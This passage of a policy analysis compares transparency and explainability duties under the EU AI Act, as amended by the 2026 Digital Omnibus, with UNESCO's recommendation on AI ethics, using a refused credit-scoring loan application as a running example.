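# Transparency and explainability duties for algorithmic systems under the EU AI Act and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics

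## What are the two texts, whom do they bind, and which duties apply now?

Transparency and explainability duties require organisations that build or use algorithmic systems to disclose how those systems work and to give understandable reasons for their results. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since 1 August 2024, makes such duties legally binding on companies and public bodies. The member states of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021. It recommends similar measures, but they are voluntary.

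People who want an explanation of an algorithmic decision seldom want the same one, as a loan application shows. A woman asks her bank for €10,000. Software that the bank bought from another company scores her 52 out of 100 based on her income, debts and payment history. The bank requires at least 60, so it turns her down. She needs reasons that let her spot a mistake in her file, contest the refusal or do better next time, and one sentence in the refusal letter may be enough. The bank's loan officer needs to know when to distrust the score, for example because the applicant is self-employed and the software's training data included few self-employed people. The software company wants to find faults in its product, such as a weight on postcodes that acts as a proxy for ethnic origin. A regulator cares less about her case than about whether, across thousands of cases, the software turns down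 women or migrants more often than other people who are just as likely to repay, so the sentence in her letter may be useless to it.

The European Commission, which proposed the Act, says it is needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision. That makes it hard to judge whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring or in a claim for public benefits.

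### A law and a recommendation

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies and authorities in every member state directly, without national parliaments having to pass their own versions. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the Act as amended, lists maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for a banned practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. The Act also lets people complain to a national authority (Article 85) and, for certain decisions, demand an explanation (Article 86).

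UNESCO's text, by contrast, is a recommendation. All 193 member states adopted it, by UNESCO's own count, but it asks each state to apply its provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures its constitution allows. A bank that ignores it faces no fine under it. The text addresses states first, both as lawmakers and as users of AI, and then gives ethical guidance to all "AI actors". UNESCO defines these as anyone involved in at least one stage of a system's life, from researchers and programmers to companies, universities and end-users. In the loan case, this includes the bank, the software company and the company's individual engineers. The applicant should be able to ask "the relevant AI actor" for explanatory information, but the text doesn't specify which of them should answer her.

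Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that most AI regulatory initiatives worldwide have so far been ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. UNESCO's recommendation is non-binding, but UNESCO meant it partly as a framework from which governments could draft their own laws, and it covers countries that the AI Act will never reach.

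However, the Act also applies to some companies outside the EU. Its scope rules, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces in their current wording, cover companies anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the EU market, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. The rules exclude systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, systems built solely for scientific research, and people who use AI privately.

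### Who is who under the AI Act

The Act assigns duties by role. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority. In the loan case, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank had built the scoring model itself and run it under its own name, it would have both roles and both sets of duties. The applicant is an *affected person*, someone about whom an organisation makes a decision with the help of an AI system. The regulator is a *market surveillance authority*, the national body that checks compliance.

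The Act defines an "AI system" as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. These systems usually use machine learning, but according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the definition can also cover systems that reason from rules and facts written by experts.

How heavy the duties are depends on the risk class. The Commission describes four:

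- *Unacceptable risk.* The Act bans nine practices outright, among them social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.
- *High risk.* Strict requirements apply before a provider may sell the system, and further duties apply to those who use it.
- *Transparency risk.* People must learn that they are talking to a chatbot, for instance, or that a video is a deepfake.
- *Minimal or no risk.* Spam filters and AI in video games fall here, and the Act adds no duties for them. When the Commission prepared its proposal, the estimate was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements at all.

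Most of the Act's requirements therefore depend on whether a system counts as high-risk, which can happen in two ways. First, EU safety law already regulates products such as lifts, toys and medical devices, and an AI component that keeps such a product safe is high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Second, a system can be high-risk if its use appears in *Annex III*, the Act's list of sensitive uses. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces the list, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

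Credit scoring falls in the fifth area, where point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score. According to a recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these systems are included because the scores determine access to money and to services such as housing, electricity and telecommunications, and may discriminate. Under the Commission's guidelines, as the law firm William Fry reports, a credit-scoring system is high-risk whatever else it does, so a provider cannot avoid the classification by bundling the score with other functions.

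Point 5(b) leaves an odd gap because it exempts systems that detect financial fraud. If the bank's fraud filter had stopped the woman's application before anyone scored it, she would still have no loan, but the filter would not be high-risk under this point. Elsewhere in Annex III, a provider may conclude that its system poses no significant risk and so falls outside the high-risk class. It must then document that assessment before marketing the system, and register the system in an EU database.

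### Transparency, explainability, interpretability

People use these three words loosely, which causes a good deal of confusion about the two texts. *Transparency* means giving the right people information about a system. The bank is transparent when it says in its refusal letter that software scored the application, and the software company is transparent when it tells the bank how often the score is wrong.

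*Explainability* is how far a person can understand an output and how it was produced. A letter that also tells the applicant that her existing debts counted most heavily against her gives an explanation.

*Interpretability* is a property of the model itself. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow the actual calculation. Suppose the bank used a short scorecard. The applicant gets 28 points for three years in the same job and 24 for a clean payment record, but none of the 20 points available for debts below a third of income, for a total of 52. She can check the addition and see that paying down her debts would raise her score to 72.

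With a more complicated model, neither she nor the loan officer can make such a check. A separate method has to produce the explanation afterwards (a *post-hoc explanation*), and the result can be clear and plausible but wrong about what the model did. *Faithfulness* refers to whether the explanation matches what the model did. A bank could meet every ordinary expectation of openness by sending her a fluent but unfaithful letter of reasons.

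### The timetable after July 2026

The Act was designed to apply in stages, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the most important stage through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table follows the amended law as set out in that regulation and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The pre-amendment dates for high-risk systems come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

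| Date | What applies from then | Earlier date |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first eight bans, staff training in AI ("AI literacy") | unchanged |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models, governance rules | unchanged |
| 2 August 2026 | General application, including Article 50 (disclosure of chatbots and AI-generated content) | unchanged |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
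| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | new |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | unchanged |

Those three sections of Chapter III contain nearly everything that would help explain a credit score: the classification rules, the requirements for the system (documentation, logs, human oversight and clear information for the deployer), and the duties of providers and deployers. As of December 2026, none of these provisions binds the bank or its supplier yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) stresses that the delay covers only Chapter III. Article 86, the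 right to an explanation, is outside that chapter, but whether it already binds anyone is less clear than the table suggests. EU data protection law applies throughout.

### Why the EU waited, and who objected

The official reason is that the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply the law were not ready. Providers were supposed to rely on harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that turn a general duty such as "accuracy" into something an engineer can test. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline of August 2025, and the European Commission argued that without standards, companies would not know what to do and authorities would not know what to check. The recitals of the European Union's amending regulation add that member states were late in setting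 up the national authorities that would check compliance.

The Commission proposed the change on 19 November 2025. Lawmakers separated it from a wider package of digital reforms so that it could pass before the old deadline. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline.

Civil society groups opposed the AI Omnibus throughout. In April 2026 more than twenty organisations, including Access Now and Amnesty International, signed EDRi's *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026), which called on the EU institutions to protect the Act and implement it without delay. After the political deal of 7 May, Amnesty International's *EU* (2026), a joint statement with eight other groups, asked Parliament and Council to reject the text. *AI Omnibus*, from the European Center for Not-for-profit Law (ECNL), calls the high-risk delay the most consequential change and objects that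 the EU reopened a finished law without a proper impact assessment or public consultation. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* grants that the new ban on intimate imagery addresses real and severe harms, but argues that it distracts from a deal that "delays safeguards, weakens transparency and creates new loopholes".

The EU's data protection authorities raised a narrower objection that is harder to answer. In a joint opinion of January 2026, they accepted that implementation was in trouble but, as Pingen reports in the law journal *eucrim*, invited lawmakers to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. The missing standards are a good reason to postpone a robustness test that nobody has yet specified, but a weaker reason to postpone the duty to give a bank clear information about the software it is buying. Lawmakers kept Article 50 on schedule, apart from a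 four-month grace period for existing content generators, but postponed the high-risk duties as a block.

The new timetable also does not depend on the standards being finished. The dates are fixed, and the recitals contain only a call for the Commission to have the supporting material ready "in due time". Other parts are already delayed. Henning (2026) reports in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that the EU register in which companies must enter their high-risk systems will not open until the second half of 2027.

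### Systems already on the market

For the loan applicant the date of 2 December 2027 may turn out to matter less than Article 111(2), the rule on older systems. A high-risk system that is on the market or in service before its start date stays outside the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus spells out how generous this is. One unit is enough: once a provider has lawfully sold a single copy, it may go on selling further copies of the same type and model with no additional obligations, for as long as the design stays the same. A credit model that one bank installs in November 2027 could go to other banks in 2030 on those terms. (The outright bans are different and apply to old and new systems alike.)

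Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the combination of delay and exemption "a loophole" while the proposal was still under negotiation. In remarks to Tech Policy Press quoted by Shadow AI Watch, he warned that it gives companies a reason to launch their riskier systems early, because those carry the most obligations. The wording of the rule supports his warning. How much this matters in practice will depend on what counts as a significant design change, and the amended text gives little guidance on that. It is unclear, for example, whether refitting a credit model on fresh data each year would count. The Act defines a related term, "substantial modification", as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. But this definition fits older systems badly,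 because they may never have gone through such an assessment.

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system has not changed. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* give 31 December 2030 for these systems, but the legal text reserves that date for certain large EU-wide IT systems. A benefits office that scores claimants with old software therefore faces a deadline that a private bank scoring borrowers with equally old software does not.

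## What does UNESCO's recommendation ask for, and has it changed practice?

Unlike the AI Act, UNESCO's voluntary recommendation has no exemption for older systems. Its principles on transparency and explainability are in paragraphs 37 to 41. Some of the demands are surprisingly strict for a text that so many countries accepted, but the exceptions are wide.

### Paragraphs 37 to 41

Paragraph 37 gives the reason for the other four. Someone who doesn't know why a system turned her down cannot argue well against the decision, and a court will struggle to work out who is liable for it. UNESCO therefore warns that a lack of transparency may infringe the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy, and adds that it "limits the areas in which these systems can be legally used". This is closer to a remark about existing law than a ban on opaque systems in, say, criminal courts. UNESCO names no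 area as off limits, and most of the paragraph is hedged with "often", "could" and "may". A government that wanted to keep an opaque system out of its courts would have to rely on its own constitution or a human rights treaty.

Paragraph 38 matters most to the woman whose bank refused her a loan. The bank should tell her that an algorithm made or informed the decision, and she should be able to ask for explanatory information. If the decision affects her rights and freedoms, she should also be able to get the reasons for it and to put her case to a designated member of staff with the power to correct it. The word "informed" is important here, because it covers a loan officer who looks at the score and then signs the refusal herself. So is the power to correct: a call-centre worker who can only read the score aloud would not do. (Article 86 of the AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation,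 but not to a review.)

The same paragraph contains the main exception. The level of transparency should always be "appropriate to the context and impact", since it may conflict with privacy, safety and security. If the bank published the exact rules of its fraud filter, fraudsters would learn how to get past it, and if it explained her refusal by comparing her with a similar customer, it might reveal that customer's debts. UNESCO does not specify who should strike the balance, so in practice the organisation that would have to disclose the information makes the first judgement. Paragraph 11 limits that judgement by requiring any restriction of human rights to have a lawful basis and be necessary and proportionate. A software company would be expected to object on grounds of commercial secrecy, which is not among the recommendation's ten principles, but the words "such as" leave the list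 of competing concerns open.

Under paragraph 39, the information should suit whoever receives it, whether applicant, loan officer or regulator, and may include the factors behind a specific prediction. Where there are serious threats to human rights, transparency "may also require the sharing of code or datasets". UNESCO leaves open who decides that a threat is serious and who would receive the code, though giving it to a regulator in confidence is very different from publishing it. The paragraph also doesn't mention the parameters produced by training, which hold most of what determines a machine-learning model's scores. An outsider with the code and the data could retrain the model, but would not necessarily end up with the same one.

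The strictest demands are in paragraph 40. Developers and other AI actors "should commit to ensuring that the algorithms developed are explainable", and UNESCO's definition of explainability extends to how each "algorithmic building block" works and contributes to the outcome. A short scorecard meets this standard because every row is a building block and anyone can see how many points it adds. The parts of a large neural network can't be explained this way, at least not in a form that a person could follow for a single score. Taken literally, the paragraph would rule out many of the models that companies now use.

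UNESCO's recommendation allows a looser reading. Outcomes "should aim to be" understandable, again as appropriate to the context. Under paragraph 70, the governments that would write the actual rules should consider "feasibility" among other factors. The developer of a complicated model can therefore argue that a full explanation isn't feasible, so developers may have to explain less about systems that are harder to explain.

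Paragraph 40 also goes further than paragraph 38 by calling for a meaningful explanation to come with the decision, without the person having to request it, unless the effect is temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low risk. It is debatable whether a refused loan falls under this exception, since the applicant might be free to apply again in three months but need the money now for a car to get to work. The paragraph refers to effects on the "end user", which probably includes the people whom a decision affects. In ordinary usage the end user would be the loan officer, but UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023), a questionnaire for officials who buy AI systems, lists patients as the end users of a diagnostic system.

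Paragraph 41 is a single sentence that ties transparency and explainability to accountability and trustworthiness, and it adds no new demand.

None of the five paragraphs requires an explanation to be true. "Meaningful", "intelligible" and "understandable" describe an explanation's effect on its reader, and a clear letter can have that effect even if it misdescribes how the system reached its decision. The word "traceable" in paragraph 40 comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation, since an inspector can compare a traceable outcome with the record of how the system produced it.

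### Justifying the method and leaving a trail

Two other paragraphs may do more to make explanations truthful than the five that explicitly address explanations. Under paragraph 26, anyone who uses AI should be able to justify using it at all and choosing a particular method. The method should be proportionate to a legitimate aim, suit the context, respect human rights and have a rigorous scientific basis. Where the consequences are hard to reverse, a human should make the final decision.

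Paragraph 26 is relevant to explainability, though it doesn't mention it. UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment turns the paragraph into practical questions, including whether the team considered non-algorithmic options and "computationally simpler approaches". If the bank found that a scorecard predicts repayment about as well as a neural network, it would have a hard time justifying the network, and with the scorecard it would not need post-hoc explanations.

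Under paragraph 43, both the technical design and the institutions around a system should make it possible to audit the system and trace how it works, and whistle-blowers should have protection. For the bank, the technical part could mean storing the inputs, model version and score for every application, and the institutional part could mean giving someone outside the credit department the right to examine those records. An audit could then reveal that a letter blamed the applicant's debts when her postcode was the cause of her low score.

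UNESCO also asks governments to provide for outside review of AI systems (paragraph 53) and to develop international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency" (paragraph 64).

### Two questionnaires

The recommendation gave UNESCO the job of developing two tools, one for countries and one for individual AI systems. UNESCO launched both in December 2022. (It also runs a project to train the officials who supervise AI.)

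UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) is the tool for assessing countries. It covers law, society and culture, science and education, the economy, and technical infrastructure. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out the assessment with a national team of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. They produce a public report and a roadmap for the government. UNESCO does not use the results to rank countries.

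Several of the questions concern transparency. The assessors must find out whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services, whether individuals can use freedom of information law to learn how the public sector uses AI, and whether regulators or courts can request information about AI systems "and their inner workings". But no question mentions explainability, and none directly covers whether a person who is refused a benefit can get the reasons.

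The Ethical Impact Assessment is much closer to the individual decision. Its "Algorithmic Explainability" section includes questions such as "Can public authorities request a copy of the code?" and "Is the code of the AI system in an open-source format?" The other questions cover whether the algorithm is open to inspection and whether the training data are known and traceable. These are good questions, but they are about access. A neural network with published code and data would do well on them even if nobody could explain why it turned a particular person down, while a secret scorecard would do badly although its owner could quickly explain any score.

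Elsewhere in the questionnaire, the buyer has to state whether affected people and regulators get "appropriate explanations", how people learn that they can request one, who reviews complaints and how long a correction takes. An especially good question is whether the system can make decisions that the people in charge lack the expertise to "critique, modify or override". UNESCO also advises buyers to avoid black-box algorithms for making decisions, which is blunter than anything in paragraphs 37 to 41. However, the section on transparency and explainability has no question about how the team checked that its explanations match what the system did.

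The answers also come largely from companies trying to sell the product. UNESCO recognises that a procurement official often won't know how a product works, and suggests sending parts of the questionnaire to the companies bidding for the contract. Each bidder then describes the openness of its own product. Outsiders could challenge these answers if governments published them, but UNESCO only encourages governments to do so.

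### Uptake by governments

Most figures on uptake come from UNESCO, and they count countries that have started. When the readiness methodology came out in 2023, UNESCO was working with "several countries". In a submission to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, UNESCO (2025) put the number at over 70 by autumn 2025. A UNESCO co-publication of March 2026 also gives "more than 70", but for countries using the two tools to implement the recommendation.

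The submission mentions completed assessments but doesn't say how many countries have finished one. Among the main projects it lists, the McGovern Foundation funds work in 15 countries, Japan in 24 and the European Commission in 18, for a total of 57 if no country appears twice. Only the Commission's project also pilots the Ethical Impact Assessment, so that tool, which deals with explanations, has had a much smaller trial than the country assessment, which doesn't.

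The submission summarises findings from some of the countries. Chile's assessment showed poor coordination between ministries on data, large gaps in knowledge about how the public sector governs technology, and little information on how technology affects vulnerable groups. In Senegal, farming tools trained on data from urban, French-speaking regions failed in rural areas. Kenya reported internet connectivity of 17% in rural areas, compared with 44% in towns. The UN commission had asked about science and innovation, which probably explains why the summary doesn't cover reasons for individual decisions. Still, a government that doesn't know which systems its agencies run would struggle to explain the results of those systems.

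*AI in Public Sector* similarly reports "significant gaps" in how public institutions carry out existing transparency commitments when they deploy AI, and offers a practical disclosure template in response. A subgroup of the UNESCO CSO and Academic Network on AI Ethics and Policy, a network of civil society groups and academics that works with UNESCO, prepared it between September 2025 and April 2026.

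### What companies disclose

There is better evidence for companies. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers collected annual reports, policies and web pages, and had a large language model fill in a questionnaire based on UNESCO's recommendation. The model was to record an answer only where a document stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries, though the report names only 14 as active participants.

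| What the company publicly reports | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| Any impact assessment of its AI | 28% |
| Ability to trace ethical impacts to a responsible person or organisation | 15.4% |
| Adherence to a named AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
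| An ethical impact assessment | 5% |
| A formal register of its AI models | 2.7% |
| An internal channel for employees' complaints about AI | 2.3% |

Companies announce strategies and committees far more often than they describe the mechanisms for putting them into practice. Paragraph 43 calls for traceability, but fewer than one company in six reports being able to trace ethical impacts to anyone. Only 9% report any controls against bias, and only 2% of those, about five companies in the whole sample, mention a third-party audit. None of the study's main findings measures whether companies give reasons to the people their systems affect, which is the central promise of paragraphs 38 and 40.

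A blank in the table means the researchers found no public statement, but a company may well keep a register of its models without disclosing it, so the percentages make actual practice look worse than it is. On the other hand, the researchers favoured companies with high market value and many employees. Large companies disclose more, so the average business probably discloses less than the table suggests. The bigger limitation is that this was a pilot year with no earlier round for comparison, so the study cannot show whether anything has changed since 2021.

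### Does a voluntary text change anything?

The same study provides the best evidence for the criticism that a non-binding text does little. Of the companies that name a framework, 53% cite the EU AI Act, although nearly half of those operate outside the EU. The next most cited are the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST (12%) and the international ISO/IEC standards (10%). UNESCO's recommendation was one of the listed options but was not among the top three, so at most about 40 of the 2,972 companies can have cited it. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, whose own recommendation is voluntary, conclude that companies are much more likely to adhere to a framework when the law compels them. The data protection results show a similar effect on a smaller scale. About 25% of companies in Europe and the UK let users have their data deleted and withdrawn from AI systems,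 compared with 16% overall, a difference the two organisations attribute largely to EU law.

Citing the AI Act requires little commitment, particularly while its high-risk duties do not yet apply. Hardly anyone cites UNESCO's recommendation, even though doing so requires just as little.

A counterargument is that the recommendation works by shaping national rules, which then bind even companies that have never heard of it, so company reports are the wrong place to look for its effects. UNESCO wrote it mainly for governments, and calls self-regulation "insufficient" in its foreword to the readiness methodology. Nigeria is the clearest documented case of its influence on national policy. According to Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, Nigeria explicitly modelled its National AI Strategy of September 2025 on the recommendation. They also name Kenya, Ghana and Mauritius.

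All four documents are strategies or blueprints, however, not laws. The study also describes binding AI rules in South Korea and China, but does not trace either to UNESCO's text. So there is decent evidence that the recommendation influences what governments plan, but much less that it has changed legal obligations. Under UNESCO's own methodology, assessors must establish whether a national strategy has a budget and a detailed implementation plan, and whether anyone has tested if it works. The study reports none of this for Nigeria. Until Nigeria's strategy leads to legislation, it gives a loan applicant in Lagos no right she could invoke against her bank.

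## What must makers and users of high-risk systems document and disclose?

On paper, a loan applicant in the EU can expect more disclosure than one in Lagos. Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, the company behind a credit-scoring system will have to compile a technical file on it, make it able to keep logs, and give the bank instructions for use. The bank will have to tell applicants that it uses such a system. The technical file, which is meant for the authorities, will contain the fullest account. The bank will get a selection from it, and the applicant will get only a notice.

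### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep it up to date. Under the amended wording, in the European Commission's *Article 11*, the documentation is for national authorities and *notified bodies*, the independent organisations that certify some products before sale. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after launch.

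The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets the minimum contents of the documentation. The provider must describe the system's general logic, what it optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters", and must give reasons for its main design choices, including its assumptions about the people on whom the system will be used. It must also record the trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements. A credit-scoring company might have to record that it chose a neural network over a scorecard, and how much accuracy it gained by using a model that loan officers cannot follow. The documentation also covers the origin and cleaning of the training data, accuracy for particular groups of people, and tests for discriminatory effects, with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

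The technical documentation required by Annex IV must describe the model and data but need not include them, so an inspector could learn a great deal about the system in general but could not recompute anyone's score from the file alone. Authorities have separate powers to go further. The annex also doesn't define "parameters". For a neural network with millions of them, the provider would presumably describe the main inputs instead, which would explain much less precisely how the system reaches a score.

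A company that makes a credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance, so quite possibly nobody outside the company reads the file before the system goes on sale. According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that may need a notified body.

Small and medium-sized enterprises can also use a shorter form, and the Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. Notified bodies must accept the form. The Commission has to design it, but the amended article sets no deadline. Many firms that sell scoring software are small, so the form's design may affect how much their files reveal about a credit score.

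If the scoring company bought its model from another company, the two must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the scoring company needs to comply. If the bank puts its own name on the software and so becomes the provider, the original supplier must hand over documentation and disclose known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. The Omnibus made breaches of either duty punishable by fines.

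### Logs

An inspector needs logs to find out what happened to one application. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to detecting risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider and the deployer.

Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. There is no such list for credit scoring, so nothing expressly requires the log to contain the applicant's data, the model version or even the score. Article 12 does require traceability that suits the system's purpose, and the provider is the first to judge what that involves, but it is hard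 to see how anyone could trace a refusal without those three items.

Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change this period, and banks keep their logs with the records that financial services law already requires. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* gives the same six-month minimum for providers. Six months is short for lending because a loan can take years to default, and comparing scores with actual repayment requires older records. An applicant also needs older records if she learns a year after her refusal that the software may have discriminated against people like her.

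### What the bank receives

Article 13 governs what passes from provider to deployer. The Omnibus postponed it without changing a word. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and it must come with instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what these must contain at a minimum:

- the provider's identity and the system's intended purpose;
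- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the deployer can expect, and circumstances that may affect them;
- known or foreseeable circumstances in which normal use or predictable misuse may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk;
- "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information that helps explain its output;
- "when appropriate", its performance for specific people or groups;
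- "when appropriate", specifications for the input data and relevant information about the training and test data;
- "where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately;
- planned changes, human oversight measures, hardware and maintenance needs and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

Providers must always disclose a system's purpose, accuracy and risks. Their duties to disclose the information that would do most to explain a score or reveal unfairness all come with qualifiers. A provider could record in the technical file that its score works poorly for self-employed people, but decide that it was not "appropriate" to tell the bank. This would be risky because, if the weakness might lead to discrimination, the provider must disclose it anyway as a risk to fundamental rights.

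Even the accuracy figure can mislead. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, points out that in recruitment it is unclear what counts as an accurate choice of candidate, so there is no firm standard to measure against. Lending has a clearer measure, repayment, but the bank can observe it only for people who received loans, not for applicants it refused.

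Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, suggests building the instructions on *model cards*, short standard documents in which developers already describe a model's purpose, data and test results. These would cover much of the list. But model cards seldom focus on risks, and Schnurr says providers would regularly have to add information about risks and about performance for particular groups. Schnurr also recommends including a change log with each new version, so that a bank can see which limitations are new.

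Article 13 also requires the information in the instructions to be "correct", a word that UNESCO's paragraphs on explanation do not use. A provider would be in breach if its instructions said that the software identifies the causes of each score when it only estimates them. The requirement does not expressly cover the individual explanations that the software produces. Article 13 requires accuracy figures for the system but does not specify any for its explanations.

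### Explainable model or good documentation?

Suppose the scoring company delivers a neural network with an excellent manual. The bank's loan officers know what a score of 52 means statistically and that it is less reliable for self-employed people, but they cannot find out why this particular applicant got 52. Has the provider complied with Article 13?

The text of Article 13 gives good grounds to think that providers must do more than supply a manual. Its first paragraph covers how the provider designs and develops the system, and instructions only come up in the second. The instructions must describe the technical measures "put in place" to help deployers interpret outputs, which suggests that the drafters expected such measures to exist. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72* reproduces the drafters' explanation that, because some AI systems are opaque and complex, their design should let deployers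 "understand how the AI system works", as well as its strengths and limitations. A recital can't create a duty by itself, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles.

The case for documentation rests mostly on the qualifiers in Article 13, which requires transparency to be "sufficient" and of an "appropriate type and degree", judged by what the provider and deployer need to meet their other obligations. The article does not mention any type of model or explanation method. Schnurr distinguishes between understanding how a system works in general and understanding why it produced a certain output, and concludes that good information about capabilities and limitations can generally satisfy Article 13. On this view, a provider needs an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation method only where an analysis of the specific field, such as lending, shows a need for one. Schnurr's reasons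 are that interpretable models are usually less accurate and that post-hoc methods also have limitations.

The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank. Members that supported or contributed to the project included Amazon, Microsoft, Booking.com, Mozilla and two national regulators. The think tank states that the views are the author's own. This reading would cost companies that sell AI less, but that does not make it wrong.

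For credit scoring I would still put less weight on it than its general form suggests.

 

Schnurr grants that specialised interpretable models can be fairly accurate on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns. Credit applications contain this kind of data, such as income, debts and payment history, so interpretable models may sacrifice little accuracy in the field where people most want reasons for decisions.

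The text also gives little support to the strictest reading, that only interpretable models are lawful. A provider could keep its neural network and add a post-hoc explanation method. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as practices that help a provider comply with several points of Article 13.

The first paragraph requires that the deployer be able to interpret the output and use it properly. The words "where applicable" qualify two items in the manual, but not this requirement. If loan officers need to know why a score is low before they can sensibly overrule it, even a good manual isn't enough. A provider could test whether officers can interpret the scores by giving them cases with some deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they catch. Annex IV requires an assessment of the technical measures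 needed to help deployers interpret outputs, but it doesn't prescribe a test like this.

### Standards and guidelines

Harmonised standards could settle much of this dispute, but they are late. The Commission requested them from CEN and CENELEC in 2023. By 2025 the two bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, was drafting one standard on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) and another on logging alone (prEN ISO/IEC 24970). Under Annex IV, a provider with no harmonised standard to apply must describe in detail how it met each requirement.

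A finished standard may not tell lenders whether a credit score needs an interpretable model. Schnurr argues that rules covering all high-risk systems can only be general, and recommends separate standards or guidelines for each field, which could specify this. The Omnibus provides for a new request to the standards bodies, but that request concerns products that must comply with both the AI Act and EU product safety law.

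The Commission must also issue guidelines under Article 96 on Articles 8 to 15, Article 25 and, since the Omnibus, the deployer's duties in Article 26. The amended provision sets no date for these guidelines, but it sets a date of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on the overlap with product safety law.

### The loan officer and the notice

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

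How well this works depends on what the officer sees. If the manual warns about self-employed applicants, she can treat a self-employed woman's score of 52 with caution. But if the system counted a loan the applicant has already repaid, the manual won't help the officer notice the mistake. She has to see the data behind the score, and it would help to know that debts weighed heavily in the result.

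The bank must also follow the instructions and, as far as it controls the input data, make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must monitor the system in operation, but it automatically fulfils this duty if it complies with the governance rules of financial services law. If it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority.

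Under Article 26(11), deployers of Annex III systems that make, or assist in making, decisions about people must inform those people that they are subject to the use of a high-risk system. The word "assist", like "informed" in UNESCO's text, means the duty applies even when a loan officer signs the refusal. The article doesn't specify when the bank must inform the applicant, and it doesn't require the bank to disclose the product's name, the score or any reasons. A sentence on the application form would probably be enough. Employers, however, must inform affected workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system at work.

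### The impact assessment

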